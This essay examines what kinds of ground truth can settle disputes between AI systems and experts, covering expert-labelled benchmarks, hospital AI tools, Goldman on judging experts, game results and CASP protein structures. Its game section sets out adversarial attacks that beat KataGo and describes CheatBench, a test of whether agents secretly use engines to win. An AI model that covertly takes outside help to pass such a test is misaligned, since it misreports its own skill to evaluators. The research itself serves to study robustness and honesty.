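# Kinds of ground truth that settle disputes between AI systems and experts

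## What it takes to settle a dispute between an AI system and experts

Ground truth is the answer against which an evaluator scores a claim. The term is common in machine learning, where developers run a system on questions with answers attached and count how often its output matches. AI systems and experts now disagree about medical scans, mathematics, forecasts and moral questions. Some of these fields have tests that can show which side was right, but it is unclear whether ethics does.

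The phrase "ground truth" has two meanings that can be confused. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) point out in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* that it ordinarily means information known to be true from objective evidence, but in AI development it means whatever answers the developers treat as correct. Those answers are often expert labels, which are supplied by human specialists. If a radiologist labels a scan "malignant", that label then counts as the correct answer for every system tested on the scan.

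### Why expert labels cannot show that a system is better than the experts

Suppose that experts label 100 yes-or-no questions and get 10 of them wrong. A system that answers all 100 correctly matches 90 labels and scores 90%. A system that copies the experts' answers, including their mistakes, scores 100%. The worse system ranks first, and readers can't tell this from the two scores. The experts would also score 100%, since the labels are their own answers, so no system can score higher than they do.

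The problem also affects lower scores. With these labels, a score of 90% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 100%. If the system's ten disagreements with the labels are all on mislabelled questions, its true accuracy is 100%. If they are all on correctly labelled questions, it got those ten wrong, as well as the ten mislabelled questions where it agreed with the label, so its true accuracy is 80%.

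A system's score against expert labels also depends on which mistakes it makes. If two systems are each right on 90 of the 100 questions, one that errs exactly where the experts erred scores 100%. One whose errors are unrelated to the experts' errors has an expected score of about 82%, made up of roughly 81 questions where system and label are both right and one where both are wrong. Training on expert labels pushes a system towards the experts' pattern of error, because it makes the system's outputs match the labels.

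One way around this is to pool the labels of a panel of experts, then score the system and other individual experts against them. A system can then score higher than an individual expert, which shows that its answers are closer to the panel's. That is some evidence of accuracy if the panel is more reliable than its members. This is often plausible, but the reason to believe it has to come from something other than the scores.

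### How far expert labels can be off

Measuring how often expert labels are wrong requires knowing the right answers independently of those labels. In *DeepFact*, a study from Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) devised a way to do this for the demanding task of checking claims in "deep research reports", the long syntheses of many sources that AI systems now write on request. The experts were PhD students, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed publication in the relevant area. They wrote the research questions themselves and chose the three resulting reports they felt surest of. They then judged whether the scientific literature supported each sentence in a sample.

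The researchers planted about a quarter of the sentences as a hidden test. They made 120 of these by putting an error into a genuine sentence, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier. Another 23 were narrow claims that they had confirmed against the cited source. The experts knew that a test existed, and their pay depended partly on passing it.

Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 planted claims correctly (60.8%). Marking every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%. Only 23 of the claims were sound, so at least 33 of the experts' 56 mistakes were corrupted claims that they accepted. This is not a general error rate for expert labels, because the planted set contained far more false claims than the reports did, and three reports per expert in a test set of fifteen implies a panel of only about five people. But these were motivated specialists working on their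 own subjects, and their labels would normally have become the answer key.

Huang and colleagues propose audit-then-score. An AI system that disagrees with the current label submits a verdict with evidence and a written rationale. An auditor compares this with the rationale behind the existing label, and the better supported answer becomes the label. The system is scored only after this audit. The same experts acted as auditors in three rounds, against progressively stronger systems, and their accuracy on the planted claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

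Some of that gain may come from looking at the same sentences four times, since no group of experts re-examined them without a system's help. In the detailed breakdown, whose figures match the first audit round, the expert had been right and the system wrong in 23 cases. The experts kept their answer in 19 of these and accepted the system's in 4. In another 16 cases both had been wrong, and the audit corrected none of them. Only disagreements trigger an audit, so it misses errors that the expert and the system share.

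The procedure also let a system influence the labels it was later scored against. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checking system, supplied the challenges in the last two rounds and then got the best results on the finished benchmark, 83.4% with one underlying language model and 87.2% with a stronger one. Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated updates may fit the labels to a challenger's habits, and they plan a fresh expert audit whenever revisions pass 5% of the verdicts. The planted sentences avoid this problem because the researchers knew the answers in advance. They had put the errors into the 120 false sentences and checked the 23 sound ones against the cited sources. When they later showed the experts how each sentence was produced, the experts confirmed 99.3% of the answers.

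Other benchmarks have faulty answer keys too. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of 200 labels on ExpertQA, an older benchmark labeled by specialists. Experts who saw neither the label nor the system's answer re-judged 30 of the disputed claims and agreed with the system on 28. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) lists several more audits. One examined benchmarks for turning questions into database queries and found that correcting the questions and reference answers could change which method ranked higher.

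### Where the ground truth behind five hospital tools came from

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) is a field study of how managers evaluate AI systems they might buy. The researchers spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital, following 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, who were evaluating five AI tools. Developers had reported high accuracy for all five, mostly as an AUC, a number with a maximum of 1 that summarises how well a tool separates cases with one label from cases with another. An AUC is therefore only as reliable as the labels, and the labels came from quite different sources.

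| Tool | Ground truth behind the developers' claim | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | Outlines by one of four experts, with a neuroradiologist's revision and approval | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three tumour regions (a related overlap score) |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | Average judgement of three paediatric radiologists | 0.989 |
| Chest X-ray triage | Diagnoses by four radiologists | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one |
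| Mammograms | Biopsy within 120 days | 0.93, which is 0.11 above radiologists |
| Breast ultrasound | Pathology, or a physician's diagnosis at one-year follow-up | 0.88, about 0.05 above experts |

Only the two breast tools have a stated margin over radiologists, and only those two had ground truth that went beyond a reading of the original image, as the arithmetic above would suggest. One manager described the bone-age tool as equal to radiologists or slightly better, but its ground truth was an average of three radiologists, so "better" can only mean closer to that average.

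(The record on the mammogram tool is not quite consistent. In their 2023 article Lebovitz and colleagues describe a breast cancer tool that "outperformed every expert" against labels from a panel of radiologists who had each seen a single mammogram. If this is the same tool, the margin is worth less than the table suggests.)

The hospital then ran its own pilots, and all five tools disappointed. For most cases the managers had used their own radiologists' judgements as ground truth, so when a tool and a label differed, they could not tell which was wrong. The brain tumour pilot led to a long argument over the hospital's own outlines, because the field has several standards for drawing them and these give different results. The managers took three tools further (bone age, brain tumour and chest triage) without a clear measure of their accuracy, because they thought that existing methods were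 poor or that an error would do little harm.

Biopsy is a better standard than expert opinion, but most patients never have one, and a missed cancer may take a year or more to become apparent.

### How an outsider can judge between experts

Those managers were themselves specialists. Someone outside the field is in a harder position, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard account of it in *Experts* (2001). Two people who claim expertise contradict each other, and a layperson has to decide which to believe without relying on her own opinion of the subject. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence she might use: each side's arguments, the number of other experts who agree with it, its credentials and ratings, its interests and biases, and its track record.

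Arguments are of limited help to a layperson because most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only a specialist can tell whether they are true. A layperson can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman counts this as a real but inconclusive sign of greater expertise, and warns that a practised debater can create a similar impression. It is easier for a layperson to find out what interests each side has. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Such a difference is a reason to trust industry-sponsored reports less, but it does not show whether a particular drug works.

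Counting heads has a flaw that Goldman sets out in terms of probability. Let H be the disputed claim, and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe it. How far their agreement should move the layperson towards H depends on this product:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

The first bracket is the evidence from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when H is true, the second bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing, however reliable X is. A thousand people who repeat whatever a guru says therefore add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Likewise, an AI system that has learned to reproduce X's labels whether or not they are true adds no evidence by agreeing with X. Credentials have part of the same problem, because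 they depend on the approval of other experts.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources. He argues that a layperson can learn which of an expert's past claims were right, even if she could not assess them when they were made, because a claim is esoteric only relative to a position, and the position can change. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000 this was esoteric to ordinary people, who could only have guessed whether it was true. On the day itself, anybody standing in a street in Santa Fe can look up and see, so the claim will have become exoteric, meaning that no special training is needed to check it. If the same person keeps making claims of this sort and they keep coming out true, a layperson can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the person knows something.

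Goldman adds that many such questions have a great many possible answers, so luck is unlikely to explain correct ones. Nobody lands a spacecraft on the moon by guessing the steps. But he thinks laypeople will only occasionally have the records they need to judge experts. A juror who hears two rival expert witnesses, for example, cannot collect their records. Even when a record is available, it supports only some claims. A good record on eclipses supports the astronomer's next claim about eclipses, but it supports other claims only to the extent that they depend on the same knowledge.

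### Six features of a test

The eclipse works as a test for several separate reasons, and other tests can have some of them without the rest.

- *Independence*: the test produces its verdict without relying on the judgement of either side. Two travellers who disagree about whether a suitcase is too heavy can put it on a scale.
- *Prior agreement*: both sides accept the test before they know its result. Two cooks who argue about whether the oven runs hot agree to go by a thermometer, and only then read it.
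- *Determinacy*: the test returns one answer to the question at issue. A key either turns in the lock or it does not.
- *Reach*: the verdict answers a larger or smaller part of the disputed question. A stopwatch shows which route to the station was quicker this morning, though not which is the nicer walk.
- *Repetition*: there are enough separate verdicts to tell skill from luck. A neighbour who calls one coin toss correctly has shown nothing, but twenty in a row would be hard to explain away.
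- *Deeper check*: there is a way to discover that the test itself gave a wrong answer. A baker who doubts the kitchen scale can put a one-kilogram weight on it.

Most of these are matters of degree. Biopsy is largely independent but has limited reach. Expert labels have plenty of repetition, but they aren't independent when the people who wrote them are party to the dispute. They also have a deeper check only where someone has arranged one, as with the planted sentences.

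Four kinds of test have settled or can settle disputes between AI systems and experts: the result of a game, a physical measurement, a later event (in nature or in human affairs), and a proof that a computer program checks step by step. There is no agreed test for moral disputes, and studies that score an AI system's moral judgements generally compare them with human ones. It is still unclear which of the six features a test of a moral claim could have.

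## Results fixed by the rules of a game

The rules of chess define checkmate as a win, so nobody needs to take a measurement to confirm the result. Games therefore gave researchers an unusually clear way to compare AI systems with human experts. Researchers could still dispute a good deal about how much a win proved, even when there was little to dispute about who had won.

### Rules that define what they judge

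Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, distinguishes rules that summarise past decisions from rules that define a practice. Someone who has several times decided not to tell a dying person the truth about an illness may turn this into a rule, but the illness and the question of whether to tell the person would exist without it. When a rule defines a practice, the actions it defines can't happen outside that practice. Anybody can throw a ball, run or swing a piece of wood, but stealing a base is possible only in baseball. Philosophers call rules that define an activity constitutive. Morawetz, writing on Rawls's idea of a practice, notes that people often treat games such as chess and baseball as the model for practices in general.

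Rawls imagines a batter who asks for four strikes because he thinks four would be best on this occasion. The other players would take it as a joke. The batter can argue that baseball would be a better game with four strikes, but that is a proposal to change the rules, and after three strikes he is still out. A chess player who loses is in the same position, since by playing she accepted what counts as losing. Prior agreement comes with the game. (Whether a moral code can bind people who never agreed to it is a harder question.)

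Someone still has to apply the rules, and can get them wrong. Kwak (2017), in *What's in a Game?*, notes that the philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Searle both often use games, Hart to explain law and Searle to explain social reality. Hart's main example is the scorer, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Players often keep score themselves and mostly agree. If they appoint an official scorer and make his rulings final, the score is in a sense whatever he says it is, because only his rulings count towards the result. But he may be careless, drunk or dishonest, and record a run when the batsman never moved. The run then counts, but recording it was still a mistake, because his job was to apply the scoring rule, which has not changed.

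Hart compares ordinary games with an imaginary one he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the scorer awards whatever he likes, so he can never be wrong. Ordinary games can survive some bad rulings, but if the scorer ignores the scoring rule often enough and the players put up with it, they are no longer playing cricket or baseball. Appeals don't remove the problem, because the last authority to hear one can also be wrong.

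So an official result can differ from the result under the rules, and people can discover this by reviewing the play. How easily they can do so depends on how much judgement the rules require. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, discusses an example from Hart's critic Ronald Dworkin, in which a boxing referee has to award a round to the more aggressive fighter. The referee has a standard to follow but no mechanical way to apply it. Even calling a strike in baseball is less mechanical than it looks. The rule book places the top of the strike zone halfway between the top of the batter's shoulders and the top of his uniform pants. Tallarita (2026), in *Calling Balls and Strikes*, argues that umpires don't follow this definition exactly but interpret it in light of shared practices and unwritten principles, though he still thinks that there are right calls and bad ones.

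Chess and Go require almost no judgement of this kind. The position of each piece is unambiguous, and a computer can check that every move was legal and that the final position is a win. Anyone with the list of moves can replay the game and confirm the result, so it can be checked much more thoroughly than a boxing result.

### From results to a claim of superiority

To call an AI system better than the experts is to make a prediction about games that nobody has played yet. The usual way to get from past results to such a prediction is the Elo rating, which takes its name from Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers gives an expected score. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then A's expected score per game is:

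E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player who leads by 100 points has an expected score of 0.64, which rises to 0.76 at 200 points and 0.91 at 400. After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant that controls how fast ratings change. With K at 20, beating an equal opponent adds 10 points. Only differences between ratings matter, so a rating means nothing outside the group of players whose games produced it.

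The formula can also convert a match score into a rating difference, but the result is very uncertain for a short match. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Both sides had agreed on the rules and time limits beforehand, and Lee had predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. AlphaGo won 4–1, a score of 0.8, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 240 points.

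Suppose instead that the two were equal, so that each game was like the toss of a fair coin. (The scoring included a half-point, which ruled out ties.) Five games have 32 possible sequences of winners. AlphaGo wins exactly four games in 5 of them and all five in 1, so its chance of winning at least four is 6/32, or 18.75%. Even a player with only a 34% chance of winning each game would do this well about one time in twenty. The match refuted Lee's prediction, but on its own it was weak evidence that AlphaGo was the better player.

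The evidence became much stronger around the New Year of 2017, when a successor, AlphaGo Master, played leading professionals on Go servers under an anonymous account and won 60 games out of 60. An equal player would have about a one in a billion billion chance of doing this. Even a player with a 95% chance of winning each game would do it less than 5% of the time, so Master's chance per game was probably higher than 95%, which corresponds to a lead of more than 500 Elo points. The games were fast, though, and the professionals didn't know whom they were facing, so they might have done better with more time. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 at a slower pace. Three games prove little, but they gave no sign that AlphaGo's advantage depended on speed.

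### What a win shows about the moves

A result settles who won, but experts often disagree about something else, such as whether a particular move was good. Losing players make many good moves, and a player can win with an unsound one, as Lee may have done in the fourth game in Seoul. He won after AlphaGo responded badly to a surprising move, the 78th of the game. Players who later studied the position with stronger programs generally concluded that the right response would have defeated his idea.

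Analysts usually judge a move with a strong engine, a program that searches many possible continuations and estimates who is winning. They can also look for contradictions among the engine's own evaluations. These evaluations are usually very good, but they are still estimates. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes tasks that ask the agent to win from a favourable position against the chess engine Stockfish or the Go engine KataGo. *CheatBench* used repeated engine searches to check its twenty Go positions, and it states that such a search does not prove that only one line of play wins. Solved chess endgames are an exception. For positions with seven or fewer pieces, computers have worked out whether each move leads to a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play, so the rules do fix the value of a single move.

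The Go task in *CheatBench* also shows how a small change in the rules can make a result less independent of the players. The agent may make at most eight moves and wins only if KataGo resigns. Engines normally resign when they estimate that their chances are very low, so the result depends partly on one player's judgement, which isn't true when the final position decides the game.

### Agreeing on the conditions

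Chess and Go have settled rules, but match organisers still have to choose the time limits, the computers and the versions of the programs. In December 2017 DeepMind announced that its new program, AlphaZero, had played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. AlphaZero had learned entirely by playing against itself, whereas Stockfish judged positions by rules that people had written and refined over many years. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind's preprint, reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million.

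Luck can't plausibly explain AlphaZero's 28 wins and no losses against Stockfish. Critics objected instead to the match conditions, which DeepMind alone had chosen. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that each side had exactly one minute per move, which kept Stockfish from spending more time on difficult positions. The version of Stockfish was also a year old, with too little memory for its number of processors and no library of prepared openings. The wins were valid under the rules of chess, but Romstad argued that they came against a weakened Stockfish.

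DeepMind published the results of a second match between AlphaZero and Stockfish in *Science* in December 2018. The programs played 1,000 games with three hours per side and 15 extra seconds for each move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish also had 32 times as much memory as before, and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. DeepMind also reported that AlphaZero won further matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening library.

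AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match, a lead of 100 Elo points, and 57.45% in the second, a lead of about 52. Some of that drop may come from the longer games, which tend to produce more draws, and some from the better settings. The evidence for the smaller lead was stronger, because the second match had ten times as many games and addressed most of the objections. The two programs still ran on different kinds of hardware, and there is no obvious way to decide when two different kinds of computer are equal. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outsiders could replay the published games but could not arrange a match of their own.

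AlphaZero also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same design. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, compares AlphaZero's ratings with those of other strong programs in all three games and finds its largest advantage in shogi. Nobody now seriously disputes that the best chess and Go programs beat human professionals in ordinary play.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

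KataGo, a Go program that anyone can download, plays far above the level of human professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. An adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from the games. It could also use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's likely next moves.

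The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, then passed too, which ended the game. The researchers scored the games under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version of Go's rules for computers that KataGo's developer had also used to train it. Those rules give KataGo no points for territory where the adversary still has stones, even stones that could not have survived. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, and KataGo would then have won. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, that is, choosing moves without looking ahead. These wins depended entirely on the choice of rules. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

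They then trained a second adversary against this corrected version, and its wins do not depend on a scoring technicality. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. When KataGo searches about 4,000 positions per move, it is much stronger than any human, but the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

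Yet human amateurs beat this adversary. Its 97% score against KataGo puts it about 600 Elo points above KataGo, so the amateurs should be rated higher still. But KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. No set of Elo ratings fits all these results, because the formula assumes that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C.

The usual evidence for KataGo's strength relies on the same assumption. Another program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, and KataGo beat ELF OpenGo. These results are a good reason to expect KataGo to beat professionals who play normally, but they provide little evidence about opponents who play in a way that neither program met in training. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. More games against the same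 sorts of opponent would not test how KataGo handles unfamiliar play.

Humans can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. Other people repeated the attack against several Go programs. KataGo is better than human experts at ordinary Go, but an expert who knows this trick can beat it consistently.

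### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, the adversary began to win again with a slightly different ring.

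*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continuing training on such positions. The second was nine rounds of training a new attack and then training KataGo to resist it. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's type of neural network. The table gives results from Wang and colleagues for systems up to May 2023, and from Tseng and colleagues for the others. All the adversaries used a version of the ring attack.

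| System under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
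| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence failed against an adversary trained to beat it, but these percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different adversaries and spent different amounts of computing on them. The nine-round version had some success against a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the computing that went into the defended system. That adversary won 81% of games when the defended system searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. An adversary trained for longer still won 42% at a much deeper search. To a human, all these rings look much alike and are easy to defend against.

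The vision transformer result suggests that the type of network is not the cause. The vision transformer program was weaker than KataGo, but Tseng and colleagues estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it searches deeply. They base this partly on its winning two of three games against professionals, though a player of equal strength would win at least two of three half the time. They also compared it with KataGo and with players on a public server. They think self-play training is a likely cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never have to learn about unusual positions. They also found an attack on the December 2023 KataGo that involves no ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it did worse against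 deeper search.

More recent work aims to find such weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which a game-playing program does badly. It works with different program designs and doesn't require training a new opponent.

Researchers have also begun to use games to test honesty. In the chess and Go tasks of *CheatBench*, the AI agent believes it is playing another AI agent in a tournament that measures how well it can play. It has an hour, six chances to restart, and tools for reading files and sending requests to other programs. The instructions don't explicitly forbid getting help from an engine. An agent that did so could win under the rules of the game, but the win would not be evidence of its skill because the moves would not be its own. Somebody would have to check how the agent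 chose its moves, which the record of the game does not include.

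## Physical measurement: predicted and measured protein structures

A protein has its shape whether or not anyone has looked at it, unlike the result of a chess game, which the rules create. People who disagree about the shape therefore have to measure it. Every two years since 1994, biologists have held the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins before the measurements become public. AI systems now produce the best predictions in most of its categories.

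A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues once they are in the chain. The order of the residues is the protein's sequence. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Reading a sequence is easy, but measuring a shape can take months or years. A structure prediction starts from the sequence and gives a position for each atom.

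Measurement can settle a dispute between two predictions, such as one from an AI system and one from a team of specialists, because the measured structure doesn't depend on either. A dispute between whoever predicted the structure and the experimenters who measured it is harder to settle, because the measured structure is then one side's claim and somebody has to go back to the data behind it.

### How CASP keeps predictions blind

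Experimenters tell the CASP organisers about structures they expect to solve soon or have solved but not yet published. The organisers release the sequences, and each group submits up to five models per protein, marking one as its first choice. The predictions are blind, meaning that groups submit them before they have access to the measured structures. This matters a great deal for AI systems because they learn from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. If a structure were already in the archive, a correct prediction might only show that the system had been trained on it.

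Once the experimenters hand over their coordinates, the organisers compute scores and independent assessors interpret them. Under CASP's rules for the latest round (CASP, 2026), assessors may not compete in the parts of the contest they assess, and participants may not contact them directly. Assessors mostly reuse the criteria of earlier rounds but may add new ones, so entrants accept the measured structure as the test in advance without knowing every detail of the scoring.

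CASP also repeats the comparison many times. In the 2024 round, CASP16, 110 research groups submitted more than 128,000 models, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. Fifty-six experimental groups supplied the 101 targets, the molecules whose structures were to be predicted.

The contest has ties to Google DeepMind, one of its competitors. John Jumper, who led the development of DeepMind's prediction program AlphaFold2, sits on CASP's scientific advisory board, as does David Baker, who leads a rival academic group. In 2025 DeepMind agreed to support CASP for about a year, according to a report in the news outlet STAT that boboviz (2025) relayed on the message board of Rosetta@home, a volunteer computing project. Such ties could influence which categories CASP includes or how it scores them,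 but they give DeepMind no obvious way to change the coordinates, which come from dozens of outside laboratories.

### The GDT_TS score

CASP's best-known score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". Software lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts how many residues end up close to their measured positions. It uses one atom per residue, in the backbone of the chain. The distances are in ångströms (Å), each a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. The score is the mean of four percentages:

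GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Here P1 is the percentage of residues within 1 Å of their measured positions, P2 the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. For each distance the software looks for the overlay that brings the most residues within range. Suppose that 60% of residues are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å. The score is then (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 83.75. A perfect prediction scores 100. (Some papers divide the score by 100, so that 0.47 means 47.)

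The four distances make the score tolerant of small errors, so a residue that is 0.9 Å out of place counts as fully correct. A residue 9 Å out of place loses no more than one 90 Å out, so a single badly placed loop cannot ruin the score of an otherwise good model. The score also ignores side chains, the parts of each residue that branch off the backbone and do much of the protein's chemistry.

In the 2020 round, CASP14, AlphaFold2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4, far above any earlier program. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that scores for single proteins improved slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, and they think that agreement for most of these proteins is already about as high as the uncertainty of the measurements allows. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* found no single-protein target in 2024 whose overall fold the predictors got wrong. If a prediction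 and a measurement differ by no more than the measurement's error, the difference can't show which is closer to the truth.

### How experimenters get a structure from data

X-ray crystallography (48 targets) and cryo-electron microscopy (49) produced nearly all the CASP16 structures. Two more came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), and the other two had only lower-resolution data without atomic positions. None of these methods produces a direct picture of every atom.

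In crystallography, experimenters grow a crystal of the protein and fire X-rays through it. The crystal scatters the rays into a pattern of spots. The brightness of each spot gives half of the information needed to reconstruct the molecule. The other half, the phase of each wave, is lost, so experimenters have to estimate it, often by starting from a similar structure or a prediction. They then calculate an electron density map, which shows where the electrons are concentrated, and fit atoms into it. They hold back a small share of the data to check how well the finished model predicts it. The mismatch is called the free R value, and a lower value is better.

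In cryo-electron microscopy, experimenters freeze many copies of the molecule in a thin layer of ice, photograph them from different angles and combine the images into a three-dimensional map. They then fit atoms into the map.

NMR works on proteins in solution. Experimenters place the protein in a strong magnetic field and record radio signals from its atomic nuclei. One type of spectrum, called NOESY, has a peak for each pair of hydrogen atoms within roughly 5 Å of each other. Several pairs often fit the same peak, so it is difficult to work out which pair produced it. Software then searches for shapes in which all the assigned pairs are close enough. The result is usually a set of about 20 slightly different models.

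A "measured" structure is a model that somebody has fitted to data, which requires judgement. The data depend on where the atoms were. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that moral observations don't depend on moral facts in this way. Other people can refit the surviving structural data and find that a published structure was wrong.

### Three disputed structures from 2020

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021; not the Huang who led *DeepFact*) did this for three targets from the 2020 round in *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. AlphaFold2 had scored poorly on one of them and only moderately on another. The team included experimenters who had solved the three structures, so in a sense both sides of the dispute were represented.

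To compare a model with the data directly, they used a measure called the DP score. It starts from two proportions. Recall (R) is the share of NOESY peaks that the model can explain, meaning that at least one pair of hydrogens that could have produced the peak is close together in the model. Precision (P) is the share of close pairs in the model for which the spectrum has a peak, with closer pairs counting for more. The two combine into a single number, F = 2RP / (R + P), which is then rescaled:

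DP = (F of the model − F of an unfolded chain) / (best possible F − F of an unfolded chain)

The rescaling is necessary because neighbouring parts of a chain are always close together, so even an unfolded chain accounts for many of the peaks. A DP score of 0 means that the model fits the data no better than an unfolded chain, and 1 means that it fits as well as the data allow. Accurate models generally score above 0.60. The score uses every possible assignment of each peak, so it doesn't depend on the experimenters' choice of which atoms produced the peak.

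| Target | AlphaFold2's GDT_TS against the measured structure | Best DP, measured structure | Best DP, any prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1055 | 90 | 0.58 | 0.63 (AlphaFold2) |
| T1027 | 67 | 0.68 | 0.58 (AlphaFold2) |
| T1029, as published | 47 | 0.27 | 0.57 (another group) |
| T1029, revised | 90 | 0.69 | 0.67 (AlphaFold2) |

T1055 is part of a protein that the vaccinia virus needs to copy its DNA. The predicted and measured structures nearly agreed, with backbones about 1.3 Å apart on average. AlphaFold2's best model had a slightly higher DP score than the best experimental one, without using any of the NMR data. But 54 peaks fit only the experimental models, while 7 fit only AlphaFold2's. AlphaFold2 still scored higher overall because its models had fewer close contacts without a matching peak in the spectrum. Huang and colleagues attributed this to better packing of the side chains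 in the protein's core. Which model fits better therefore depends partly on how heavily one weights each kind of mismatch, but the models are so similar that the difference matters little.

For T1027, the measurements favored the experimental structure over AlphaFold2's prediction. This protein is a luciferase, an enzyme that a small sea creature uses to make blue light. In the NMR structure, a helix at one end of the chain sits in a pocket in the core. AlphaFold2 put a helix from the other end of the chain into that pocket, which doesn't have room for both. All the experimental models fitted the data better than AlphaFold2's best model, and other NMR measurements did not support AlphaFold2's arrangement of either end.

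AlphaFold2 may still have been partly right about T1027. The protein moves a good deal, and a few peaks fit AlphaFold2's version and not the published one. Huang and colleagues suggest that a small fraction of the molecules may take the predicted shape at any moment. AlphaFold2 had learned from an archive in which nearly every protein has a single structure, and it predicts a single structure too. "What shape is this protein?" has no single answer if the protein switches between two, so determinacy depends on the molecule as well as on the method. (AlphaFold2 also paired up the protein's ten sulphur-bearing residues in a way that agreed well with the experiment. This included two bonds that the NMR structures alone had not settled beyond doubt.)

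### The structure that the experimenters revised

AlphaFold2's conspicuous failure was T1029, a protein that a type of bacterium needs to regulate biofilm growth. The predicted structure scored 47 (0.47 in the paper's notation), and its backbone was on average about 7 Å from the published one. The best score from any group was 50.

The published structure had passed the standard quality checks, but its DP score was at most 0.27. More than half of the models submitted to CASP fitted the experimenters' list of peaks better than the published structure did. The experimenters and the assessors then re-examined the spectra together and found that the original analysis had left out many peaks because it had kept only those that were easy to assign. With a fuller list, the published structure's score rose to about 0.5, which was still poor.

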